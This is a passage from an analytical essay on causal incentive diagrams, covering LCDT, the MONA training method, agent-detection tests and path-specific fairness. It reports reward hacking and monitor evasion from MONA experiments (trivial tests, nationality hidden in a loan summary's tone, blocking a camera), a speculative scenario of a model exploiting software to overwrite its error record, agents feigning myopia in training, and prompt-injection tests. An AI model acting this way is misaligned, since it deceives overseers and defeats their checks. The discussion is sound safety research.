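The rules can also conflict. Kenton and colleagues mention a user's preferences as a good example of something we care about, but it is far from clear how to *set* a preference. A moving essay, a free toy panda and a month of advertising might all lead visitors to give the same answer in a survey, yet affect their later clicks differently. A modeller who strictly required a clear method of intervention would therefore have to remove the variable the designers wanted to protect. It may well be sensible to keep the variable and put what people care about ahead of the model's precision, but none of the rules requires this.

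### A test for agents

The two drawings of the Q-learner showed different parts of the system as the agent, and most of *Discovering Agents* is about how to decide which part is the agent. Kenton and colleagues define an agent, roughly, as something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would charge a different price if its customers cared more about price and the firm knew it. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

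Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four it slides the wrong way. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90% of the time and otherwise in the left-hand one. The mouse's chances of getting it are

$$\text{right: } 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70 \qquad\qquad \text{left: } 0.75 \times 0.1 + 0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.30$$

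so it goes right. If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, it will start going left. It will also start going left if we leave the cheese alone but change the floor so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four.

To turn this into a test, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node, its *mechanism*, which represents the rule that determines the variable. An experimenter changes one mechanism and sees which others respond. The test identifies the mouse's choice as a decision because the mouse's decision rule responds to changes in the ice and in the placing of the cheese, but would stop responding if the choice no longer had any effects.

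To tell a utility from a mere means, the experimenter cuts off the variable's effects and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in what determines it. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would ignore changes in the ice, so its position is only a means. Getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, but the mouse still responds to changes in how it can get the cheese, so getting the cheese is its utility. Kenton and colleagues prove that this test labels every node correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally to a change of mechanism.

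The test reveals an ambiguity in one of Everitt and colleagues' diagrams. They proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts, instead of for real clicks. In their diagram, no path leads from the recommender's decision through the user's changed opinion to the reward, so they concluded that there was no control incentive on opinion. But the diagram is the same however the designers train the model. On the panda site, they could train it on records of ordinary visits, in which people who have clicked one panda go on to click all the others, or on records of visitors who each saw a single link, as in the proposal discussed earlier.

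| Records | Prediction for cats | Prediction for pandas | Plan chosen | Plan after retraining, if pandas stopped changing opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visits | 0.97 | 2.0 | pandas | cats |
| One link per visitor | 0.97 | 0.66 | cats | cats |

With ordinary records, but not with single links, the recommender adapts to the way pandas affect opinions. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as influencing visitors in a goal-directed way. Everitt and colleagues' text makes clear that they had the safer method in mind, but the diagram doesn't show this. Kenton and colleagues say that the example "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis", including the work on path-specific objectives. They conclude that we can trust such analysis only if the mechanisms of all variables other than decisions are independent of other mechanisms. A click model trained on visitors'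 behaviour breaks this condition.

The test also applies to the Q-learner. If panda posts stopped changing opinions, the learner as a whole would adapt, but a comparing step with fixed numbers would not. Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat in the same way. An existing thermostat is not an agent by itself, because it would not adapt if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent, because its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues recommend including the creation process when the aim is to detect goal-directed behaviour, which again favours the diagram of the whole learner.

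Kenton and colleagues discuss a related objection that Christiano made privately in 2019. In an *actor-critic* system, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor takes the action with the highest prediction. If we draw only the critic as an agent, its goal is accuracy, and the analysis finds no incentive to influence the world or the reward, although in practice the system tries to influence both. This drawing fails the test because the actor adapts too. The correct diagram has two agents, but the definition of a control incentive covers only diagrams with one. They get the expected answer from a coarser diagram, which treats the whole system as a single agent and gives it incentives to influence both the state of the world and the reward.

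They describe the diagram with two agents and the coarser one as both accurate. The test rules out an inaccurate diagram but leaves these two, and the existing definition identifies the incentive only in the coarser one. Carey reports that the Q-learner has the same problem. If we add the stored estimates to the narrow diagram as a second decision, with accuracy as its goal, the same variables meet the criterion as before.

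The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out a utility, the test labels its direct causes as utilities instead. Without a node for total clicks in the panda model, the first click and the opinion would both count as utilities, as if the recommender valued the opinion for its own sake. If the modeller leaves out a decision, the test labels the variables it directly affects as decisions.

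Carey points out that the analysis also depends on which things the modeller treats as ordinary variables and which as mechanisms. In a model of a single visit, for example, a visitor's lasting tastes might be part of the mechanism that turns links into clicks, but in a model of a whole year they would be a variable that the recommender changes from month to month. He thinks this dependence needs further research.

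### Holding all other agents fixed

Another way to avoid an arbitrary list of held-fixed variables is to use a general rule. MONA, for example, removes incentives on everything beyond the current step. LCDT, or "lonely" causal decision theory, uses a different rule. An LCDT agent reasons like an ordinary causal decision theorist, except that it assumes it cannot influence any other decision in its diagram, including its own later ones. In the graph, it deletes the last arrow of every path from its own decision to another decision.

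*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, which introduced the rule in 2021, presents it as a response to the danger of deceptive AI. Designers would like to forbid deception and allow everything else that makes a system competent, but they lack a good definition of deception. LCDT doesn't need one, because the usual reason to deceive people is to change their decisions, and an agent that sees no way to affect anyone's decisions lacks that reason.

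The designer no longer has to decide which parts of the world are delicate, but does have to mark which nodes are decisions. On the panda site, that choice determines whether the recommender still prefers pandas. Suppose we draw a node for each of the visitor's five possible clicks. If we treat clicking as an automatic response to a link, the diagram contains no decisions besides the recommender's, so LCDT deletes nothing and the recommender shows pandas as before. If we treat clicks as decisions, the recommender assumes it can't influence any of them, so cats and pandas score the same.

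The test for agents would favour the second treatment, since people would stop clicking if links led nowhere. But neither treatment gives the result the designers wanted, a recommender that seeks clicks without seeking to change opinions. LCDT doesn't directly protect opinions, because they aren't decisions.

The rule can also leave people unprotected. In the barging game, an agent could reach its ice cream sooner by pushing somebody into a river. Suppose it has to choose its whole route in advance, in a single decision. The person's position is not their decision, at least once the agent has pushed them, so LCDT deletes nothing and the agent pushes them in. An objective that holds the person's position fixed prevents this, but only because a designer thought to put it on the list.

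LCDT works better when the problem is influence on somebody's decision. LCDT would also delete the arrows that Sahbane and colleagues blocked in their signalling games, so we can expect the same mixed results: an honest defender in one game and a signaller that learns nothing in the other. When LCDT deletes an arrow, the decision at the end of it still needs an input, so the designer must choose a baseline, as with a path-specific objective.

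A general rule is more determinate than a list that each designer draws up separately, and it is harder to adjust for convenience. But a determinate rule can still protect the wrong things, so LCDT needs a further argument that an AI system should leave other agents' decisions alone.

### Is agency a matter of perspective?

LCDT and the test for agents both assume that we can tell where the agents are. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that there is no answer to this until we have chosen a *reference frame*, a set of commitments about what to count as an agent. They start from a common account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these depends on a choice:

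- **Boundary:** We can draw the boundary of a person using a stick so that it includes the stick or leaves it out. We can likewise count all the layers of a neural network as part of an agent, or only the last few.
- **Source of action:** Whether a system originates its actions depends on the choice of causal variables. Here Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who say that their test is relative to such a choice.
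- **Goal:** We can describe a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C as having the goal of setting it to 20°C.
- **Adaptation:** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule counts.

This seems to support the sceptic, particularly because Abel and colleagues call the commitments arbitrary. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of reference frames to later work.

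Their examples show that we have to make these choices, but not that the choices are arbitrary. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the track. A signalling engineer measures speed relative to the track because the aim is to keep trains apart, and whether two trains collide doesn't depend on the frame.

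Similar facts hold for recommenders, such as which links one will show tomorrow, or what it will show after retraining if visitors learn to resist. These facts don't depend on what we call an agent, and a description that helps us predict them is better than one that doesn't. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds, roughly, that we should describe a system as an agent when it is useful to do so. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that this view could become a rule for choosing frames by their power to predict or explain, though they consider it an open question which rules are defensible.

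Predictive power is a reason to draw the whole Q-learner if we want to know what training will produce, and to separate taste from knowledge if they respond differently to an announcement. But once the modellers agree on all their predictions, it gives them no reason to prefer one name for a change over another.

A path-specific objective could instead use the causal model with which the agent predicts the results of its actions, so the designer would not have to invent one. Carey discusses a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt implying that an agent must have learned the causal structure of its environment if it performs well under a wide enough range of interventions. But he notes that real systems are not that general, and that what they have learned may be spread over millions of numerical weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. Even with full access, a designer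 might find no variable for opinion, only hundreds of quantities that each predict some part of a visitor's behaviour. Someone would then have to decide which of these make up the visitor's opinion.

### From "no rule selects it" to "arbitrary"

The choice of diagram need not be arbitrary, even though the sceptic is right that the theory of incentives doesn't determine it. A shopkeeper can't use arithmetic to decide whether to count eggs or boxes of eggs, but one who sells eggs by the box has a good reason to count boxes. Reasons for preferring one diagram to another can likewise come from experiments on its arrows, the question the designer needs to answer, or what people care about.

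The sceptic also assumes that choosing a diagram amounts to choosing what to hold fixed. Farquhar and colleagues list defining the graph and deciding what is delicate as separate difficulties, and call the second "a complicated ethical decision". Even if every modeller drew the same panda diagram, it would not mark opinion as off limits or the first click as a legitimate target. The designer has to add those marks, and users or regulators who can see the diagram can argue about them.

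Objecting is much harder if the designer left a variable out of the diagram. For example, a user who looked for the variable representing their opinions would not find it.

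## When the training procedure itself does the blocking

Suppose the panda site picks its links one at a time, and its training program scores each choice only by whether the visitor clicked that link. Clicks on later links then never count in favour of the first one. Careful modellers who disagree about how to represent a visitor's mind in a diagram should still agree about this, because they can check it in the code. A defender of held-fixed variables can therefore reply to the sceptic that the held-fixed set is sometimes a fact about how the agent learns, which a diagram can get right or wrong.

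### Three things a diagram may describe

Whether this reply works depends on what the diagram is a diagram *of*. There are at least three candidates for the same recommender.

| Diagram | What its arrows describe | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | what the agent's actions really affect | experiments on the site |
| Training | which results change the agent's future choices | the training code |
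| Belief | what the trained agent expects its actions to affect | tests of its behaviour, or study of its internal workings |

Clicking a first panda link makes a visitor fond of pandas and so leads to more clicks. This effect is part of the environment and doesn't depend on how the site trains its recommender. The later clicks are utility nodes for the choice of the first link if the training program adds up the clicks from the whole visit, but not if it scores each link separately. The recommender's beliefs are a separate question. A program that stores one number for each kind of link has no beliefs about opinions, whereas a large language model has been trained on a lot of text about how people come to like things.

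In a claim about control incentives, the utility nodes come from the training and the paths to them come from the environment. The claim is a prediction of what training would reinforce if it worked perfectly. Intent depends instead on the agent's beliefs and goals, so an agent could intend to change a variable even if its training gave it no control incentive on it.

Reading the code is harder than it sounds, because training often has several stages. A company might judge each link separately in daily training but, at the end of each month, keep the version of the recommender that got the most clicks per visit. The monthly choice favours pandas even though the daily training doesn't. Population-based training had a similar effect in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. A training diagram therefore has to include every stage where a person or program chooses between versions.

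### How MONA trains an agent

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with rewards that arrive much later, so an agent can learn a *multi-step reward hack*, a plan that earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject and that needs at least two steps to work. *MONA*, whose name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", prevents later rewards from flowing back to earlier actions. The two methods choose the action $a_i$ to maximise different quantities:

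$$\text{ordinary: } \; r_i + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma\, r_{i+1} + \gamma^2 r_{i+2} + \dots\big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \; r^I_i + r^A_i$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for step $i$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. In the formula for MONA, $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward and $r^A_i$ is the approval of an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. A MONA agent can still carry out a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is useful.

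The paper's Theorem 3.1 describes the resulting incentives. Let the action $a_i$ lead to the state $s_i$, which leads to $s_{i+1}$ and so on, and let each state determine the reward for its step. Under ordinary training, every reward from $r_i$ onwards is a utility node for $a_i$, so for each later step $j$ there is a path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$$

By the control-incentive criterion, the diagram admits an incentive on all these states and rewards. Under MONA, the only utility nodes for $a_i$ are $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$, and the only paths to them are

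$$a_i \to s_i \to r^I_i \qquad\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r^A_i$$

No path leads from $s_{i+1}$ or any later state to either node, so the agent has no control incentive on the later states and rewards.

The theorem's claim that an ordinary agent *has* incentives on all later states is slightly too strong, because the criterion only shows that such incentives are possible. The theorem also leaves an incentive on the approval itself. If a misleading explanation would make a human overseer think better of an action, the agent gains by giving one.

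Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA leaves out the later clicks altogether, so the designer needs no simulator, baseline or cross-world assumption. But MONA blocks *every* path through later steps, including those the designer would want the agent to use, and the overseer has to make up for the loss.

In principle the overseer can make up for all of it. If the approval equals the reward that the best possible policy would go on to collect, MONA finds that policy. If it equals what a human expert would collect, MONA does at least as well as the expert, so it can improve on an agent that only imitates the expert. But no overseer knows the best policy for a hard task. The paper's example is the 37th move in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. An agent that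 needed their approval would probably never have learned it.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards also reinforced earlier steps.

In the first setting, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, solved short programming problems in two steps, first writing ten tests and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems, evaluated it on 500, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The model was already too good at such problems for training to improve it much, so they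 told it that it was a bad programmer.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later it wrote programs that returned a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list. It got less training reward, but its programs did much better on a separate set of good tests, so the lower reward did not reflect worse performance.

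The second setting was a loan office. The model summarised an application, and then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the summary. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers had made up the applications so that the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time, and matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

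$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-1) = 0.4$$

MONA reached roughly this level. The ordinary agent exceeded it, with almost no penalties from the monitor, by hiding the nationality in the tone of the summary. When a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary stressed how little money she had left. When they changed the nationality on many applications but kept the original answers, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while MONA's hardly moved. All five seeds for each method are consistent with this account.

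The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per move. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. The researchers calculated the approval from a policy that behaves as intended, and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised, from 1 (which is MONA) to the full 50. Agents with short horizons behaved as intended, while those with long horizons learned the hack. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, though even with large errors some horizons gave good results without hacking. Without approval, agents with the shortest horizons failed at the task.

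The researchers designed the three settings to invite multi-step hacks, so the results are weak evidence of how often such hacks arise elsewhere. In a fourth setting, two agents bid in a series of auctions. Ordinary training never settled on the collusion the researchers had expected, so MONA had nothing to prevent. In 2025 the researchers advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, whose hacks people could still find and correct. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a survey from Google DeepMind, also notes the loss of performance from myopic training. Most related methods had not been tested in frontier AI systems, and the survey describes myopic training with approval as an exception.

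### What the designer still chooses

With MONA, the designer doesn't have to list the delicate parts of the world, but somebody still has to decide where a step ends and what the overseer approves. We can see how much depends on these decisions by applying MONA to the panda site's choice of a first link.

| What counts towards the first choice | Cat | Panda | Link chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The click on that link | 0.5 | 0.4 | cat |
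| That click, plus a forecast of later clicks if only cats follow | 0.97 | 0.78 | cat |
| That click, plus a forecast of later clicks if the site then shows whatever the visitor is likeliest to click | 0.97 | 2.0 | panda |
| All five clicks, with the whole visit as one step | 0.97 | 2.0 | panda |

In every row, an action earns no reward from later steps, yet two of the four recommenders try to change visitors' opinions. In the third row, the overseer correctly predicts that visitors who click a panda will click four more, and approves. The theorem allows this because a visitor's opinion changes immediately and is therefore part of the state $s_i$, on which a MONA agent may have a control incentive. An overseer who disapproved of the change would prevent it, but the site would then rely on the overseer's judgement about opinions.

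*MONA* discusses six ways to construct the approval, ranging from an overseer imagining how they would finish the task themselves to a full replay of what the agent goes on to do in the real world. The replay gives the same result as ordinary training. Between these extremes, an overseer might consult a prediction market, where traders bet on the outcome. In the loan office, the traders might notice that a summary hinted at nationality and bet that it would earn a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was good.

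*MONA* tested one of the intermediate options in the loan office. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the result was used as the approval. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to decide by nationality. The agent's training still ignored its own later decisions, but the frozen model's decisions were similar enough to substitute for them. The paper concludes that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what the action leads to.

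The same problem can develop more slowly if the overseer is itself a program that learns. *MONA* classes Everitt and colleagues' recommender, which earns reward for predicted clicks, as a special case of its method, and both have the same weakness. An approval model that learns from ordinary visits to the panda site will approve of pandas. No reward flows back during a visit, but retraining the overseer on old visits changes what it approves in new ones.

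The length of a step matters because MONA does not prevent hacks that fit inside a single step. In the second step of the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. Similarly, readers of the partisan news site are more likely from the start to click a partisan article than a moderate one, so a recommender that considers one link at a time will still radicalise them.

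Shorter steps are safer but rely more on the overseer. In a version of Camera Dropbox where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, the more boxes the hack required, the longer the horizon could be without the agent learning to hack. But designers seldom know in advance how many steps a hack will take. The paper advises making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, a limit people can at least measure.

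Follow-up work has begun to test more realistic overseers. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first checked the original data for agents with neural networks. Ordinary training ended with the hack in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA ended with the hack in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. He then replaced the ideal approval with the difference between the predictions of two simple classifiers trained on examples of play, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting hacking.

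Heath's best agent of this kind never hacked, but it did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and he points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most of his results come from a single run. The results don't show whether a learned overseer can be both safe and useful. He suggests trying MONA on recommenders, where shifting users' preferences takes many steps, and expects the main difficulty to be designing an approval signal that captures what users really value.

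The reply to the sceptic therefore works for part of the choice. Once the code and the overseer are given, it is a fact that later rewards don't count. This fact is more definite than a line between taste and knowledge, and outsiders can check it without a theory of the visitor's mind. But we can't tell from the code why a step should be one link rather than one visit, and two competent teams could choose differently.

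### Does the trained agent inherit the blocked path?

So far we have assumed that an agent ends up caring about whatever its training counts. Abram Demski's *Partial Agency* gives a reason to expect this in ordinary cases. Learning requires repeated feedback on similar tasks, so it tends to divide experience into episodes and score each part by its own results. Demski considers a network that answers a series of questions and could make the second question easier by giving a slightly worse answer to the first. The loss on the first question weakens the parts of the network that did the manipulating, while the gain on the second strengthens all the parts that answered it, including those that did nothing to make it easier. Demski compares these last parts to parasites, because they benefit from the manipulation without being weakened for it and eventually displace the parts that manipulate.

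The panda site works the same way if it scores each link separately and uses different parts of its program to choose the first link and the later ones. The part that chooses the first link gets credit for 0.1 fewer clicks per visitor when it shows a panda instead of a cat. The parts that choose later links get the credit for later clicks, so training leads the site to show a cat first.

Demski notes that manipulation can survive if the same part of the network happens to do both jobs, though he considers this fragile. It need not be fragile on the panda site. Suppose the recommender can't tell a first link from a later one, and learns only how often people click each kind of animal. If it already shows pandas to everyone, ten visitors click four of their ten first links, and those four visitors see and click sixteen more. That makes 20 clicks on 26 links, or 77%, compared with 50% for cats,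 so the recommender keeps showing pandas even though its training credits each link only with its own click. If it had started with cats and occasionally tried a panda, it would have found that people click pandas about 40% of the time, and kept showing cats.

Demski concludes that selection tends to produce partial agency by default, though he doesn't claim that every learning algorithm does. He also warns against trying to build partial agency by carefully balancing incentives so that an agent has no reason to care about a particular channel. Even if selection neither favors nor disfavors agents that care about the channel, it can still produce agents that do.

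Suppose visitors were equally likely to click a first cat or a first panda. Training that scores each link separately would favor neither. A recommender that showed pandas in order to change opinions would do as well as one that had never considered opinions, so whichever tendency the recommender started with could survive training. The warning also applies to path-specific objectives, which give an agent the same score whatever happens to the delicate state. In the original panda example, training on such an objective selects against the panda plan, but only because the plan loses 0.31 clicks on the routes that bypass opinion.

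The argument about parasites also weakens if the network develops a single planner that guides all its answers, because the planner then benefits from its own manipulation. A *mesa-optimizer* is a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Demski adds that such a system could behave myopically on every training question even if it has a different goal.

In the comments, Wei Dai argued that training on questions and answers could produce a mesa-optimizer whose goal is a low value in the memory that stores its error. While it was weak, it would pursue this goal by answering a very wide range of questions well. Once it understood the computer well enough, it might output a string that exploited a software flaw, take over the machine and overwrite the stored error or the correct answer. Cutting off later rewards would not prevent this, because the answer, the tampering and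 the reduced error all belong to the same question, which makes it a single-step hack in MONA's terms.

Evan Hubinger agreed that this was possible but said he would be very surprised to see it. He expected mesa-optimizers to adopt goals that are simple and easy to define in terms of their inputs. For example, evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a desire to spread their DNA, which would have required a complicated understanding of the world. Caring about a memory location seemed to him more like caring about DNA.

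Dai replied that if the questions were varied enough, a system with a simpler goal would score worse than one that cared about the stored error, so enough further training should favour the system that cared about the error. He added that something else might happen first, such as a system only pretending to share its trainers' goal. Demski thought Hubinger was probably right, but he accepted Dai's point that myopia doesn't guarantee that a system will always change its answers to fit the world and never change the world to fit its answers. Hubinger worried more that an agent with long-term goals might pretend to be myopic during training because that would help it survive the training.

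This disagreement is about what kinds of goals training tends to instil, so no diagram of the training procedure could settle it. *MONA* acknowledges that its method removes the incentive for multi-step hacks that reinforcement learning would otherwise create, but doesn't guarantee that an agent will never carry one out. A model whose developers had already given it a character of its own might do so for reasons unrelated to this stage of training.

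In the paper's Camera Dropbox experiment, the researchers started MONA's training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. So MONA can remove an existing hack when the overseer's approval favours another action, at least in a small network. The loan office result is less reassuring. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the ordinary agent would have earned more by mentioning nationality openly. The agent kept hiding it, so a prediction based on the training code alone would have been wrong. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training, which limited what it tried.

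### Diagrams in language-model agents

A language model can also draw a causal influence diagram of its own task. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, had models do this before acting on a user's behalf. The model receives the task and a list of possible actions, then builds a diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows. It labels each utility node as helpfulness or safety, and a program checks the diagram for errors such as loops. The diagram then goes into the model's instructions as text. After each step, the model can revise the diagram based on what it has seen.

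In one test, a user asked an agent to forward the latest message on a phone, and the message contained a verification code. An agent with an ordinary safety prompt said it shouldn't share sensitive information, and then shared the message. The agent whose diagram had a utility node called "Privacy Violation" asked the user for consent first.

Hahm and colleagues tested the method on three collections of tasks. The figures here are for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

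| Tasks | Refusals of risky tasks with a diagram | Gain over a safety prompt | Refusals if the model never revises the diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling a phone | 80% | 54 points | 37% |
| Running computer code | 47% | 16 points | 46% |
| Harmful requests of many kinds | 87% | 13 points | 85% |

Revision mattered most in phone tasks, where the danger often appeared only after the agent had started. In one task, the user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and earlier messages show that the user and the friend are planning a theft. On harmless phone tasks, the agents with diagrams were up to 14% less successful, mostly because they asked for consent before reading messages. Each action also cost about three times as much. Since the agents with diagrams did more computation, some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning rather than the diagram.

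These diagrams draw the model's attention to side effects so that it will avoid them, which is almost the opposite of what a path-specific objective does. They also block no paths, because the model's training stays the same and the diagram is only text that the model may or may not act on. The model itself chooses which variables to include, and other people can influence that choice. Hahm and colleagues tested ten tasks in which a message or post contained hidden instructions for the agent. GPT-4o resisted seven of these attacks with a diagram and one with the safety prompt. But Gemini 1.5 Pro resisted only one with a diagram, and the attacker's text sometimes led both it and Qwen2.5 to add incorrect nodes to their diagrams.

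Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives another reason not to confuse a description of incentives with the incentives themselves. He regards Everitt and colleagues' diagrams as describing incentives a system already has, and argues that an incentive is real only if it enters the agent's own decision problem. In 240 runs with two language models, telling an agent about incentives in its prompt had no detectable effect on its success rate. Giving it more resources raised its success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at nearly five times the cost. The extra computation would probably help even an agent that responded to no incentives, so only the prompt result is relevant to Su's argument. That result also concerns success at everyday tasks, and prompts might have more effect on whether an agent manipulates people.

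There seems to be no public example yet of a large model trained on a path-specific objective. The experiments described earlier used only small games and a simulated news site. Researchers have trained a language model with MONA, but MONA drops all later rewards instead of recalculating them with chosen variables held fixed. For example, to train a chatbot on a path-specific objective that ignored its effect on users' political views, a developer would need a way to estimate how each conversation would have gone if those views had developed as they would under a default chatbot.

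## Moral and legal grounds for protecting a variable

A developer who trained a chatbot to ignore its effect on users' political views would need a reason for choosing political views rather than, say, users' vocabulary. The reason could be a law, a professional role or a moral principle. A choice supported by such a norm isn't arbitrary, even though the norm doesn't appear in any causal diagram. But a norm can give a modeller good reason to protect something and still leave it unclear which variable to protect.

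### From a norm to a variable

Farquhar and colleagues give five reasons not to reward a state directly. Some of these reasons are more helpful than others to a modeller deciding what the protected node stands for.

| Reason not to reward the state | Example | What a modeller can identify from it |
|---|---|---|
| The law forbids the reward | the market price of an asset | a published number |
| A division of roles | a judge who ignores political consequences | whatever the role excludes |
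| The reward is unenforceable | the program that calculates the reward | particular code and memory |
| The values have no ethical ranking | political views | a broad subject |
| Nobody can describe the ranking reliably | many things people value | very little |

The market price is the easiest case because modellers are unlikely to disagree about what it is. Suppose a trading agent holds 1,000 shares priced at \$10, and its score is the value of its portfolio at the end of the day. Buying 100 more pushes the price to \$10.50. Even if the agent pays \$10.50 for each new share, its old shares are now worth \$500 more. If the score holds the price at \$10, the purchase gains the agent nothing. The method also fits the legal rule, which concerns *deliberate* influence on the price. A path-specific objective removes the incentive for such influence but still allows trades that happen to move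 the price.

The law is a reason to protect the price, but it doesn't settle which arrows to block. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that the shares will be worth \$11 next week, but an order for 10,000 of them would push the average price it pays up to \$11.50. If its objective holds the price at \$10, the agent expects to gain \$10,000, places the order and loses \$5,000. It also disturbs the market far more than an agent that accounted for its effect on prices. The designer should therefore count each order's effect on its own cost, but ignore its effect on the value of the shares the agent already holds.

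Roles can be nearly as definite. An AI system that drafted rulings on benefit claims could have the same role as a human judge, and its designers would then leave a ruling's effect on the next election out of its score. Lawyers have already developed this exclusion for human judges, though they still argue publicly about its limits. For example, if a ruling would leave thousands of people without an income, that is a political consequence, but it may also be evidence about what the legislature meant. In Farquhar and colleagues' other, clearer example of a role, one agent evaluates a second agent using a performance measure, which is just a number in a database. The designers may choose not to reward the second agent for changing that number.

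A reward program's code is also easy to identify. It is harder to say what to protect when the reward comes from people's ratings, because the process that produces the reward includes the raters' opinions.

It is much harder to decide when to protect user preferences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may be unethical for a system to systematically influence users' beliefs, preferences and political views. But a weather forecast systematically changes beliefs about the weather, and nobody wants to prevent that. Without an ethical ranking, it is also hard to decide whether a user's opinion about the safety of a local bridge counts as a political view to protect.

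Vagueness is even less of a guide to which variables to protect, because almost everything people value is hard to describe in a reward function. The ranking of a variable's values can be vague even when the variable itself is clear. For example, anyone can count the shops in a town centre, but it is hard to say which mix of shops is best. With user preferences, both are vague, yet Farquhar and colleagues call preventing the manipulation of those preferences an archetypal use for their method.

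### Fair and unfair routes to a decision

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning face a similar choice about which causal routes from a person's sex or race to a decision are acceptable, but they have more law to guide them. Their usual example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments. It appeared in the overall figures because women applied more often to departments that were harder to get into.

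A hypothetical college with two departments would produce the same figures. Engineering admits 60% of its applicants and English admits 20%, regardless of sex. Of the men, 60% apply to engineering, compared with 37.5% of the women.

$$\text{men: } 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.44 \qquad\qquad \text{women: } 0.375 \times 0.6 + 0.625 \times 0.2 = 0.35$$

The causal graph has a direct arrow from sex to admission and a second route through the choice of department. To measure the direct effect, we calculate the fraction of women the college would admit if they applied to the departments they would have chosen as men. This nested counterfactual is 0.44, the same as the admission rate for men. The direct effect is therefore zero, and the entire nine-point gap comes through the choice of department.

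Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of sex or race on the outcome along "disallowed" causal paths. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the same idea to individuals. They consider a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had their sex differed only along the unfair paths. Under both definitions, whether the invented college discriminates depends on which paths we call unfair.

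| Verdict on the route through department | Gap that counts as discrimination |
|---|---|
| Fair | 0 points |
| Unfair | 9 points |
| Unfair only because the college cut admissions to English from 30% to 20% after noticing that women preferred it | 2.25 points |

In the last row, the college would have admitted 48% of men and 41.25% of women without the cut, so the cut caused all but 6.75 points of the gap.

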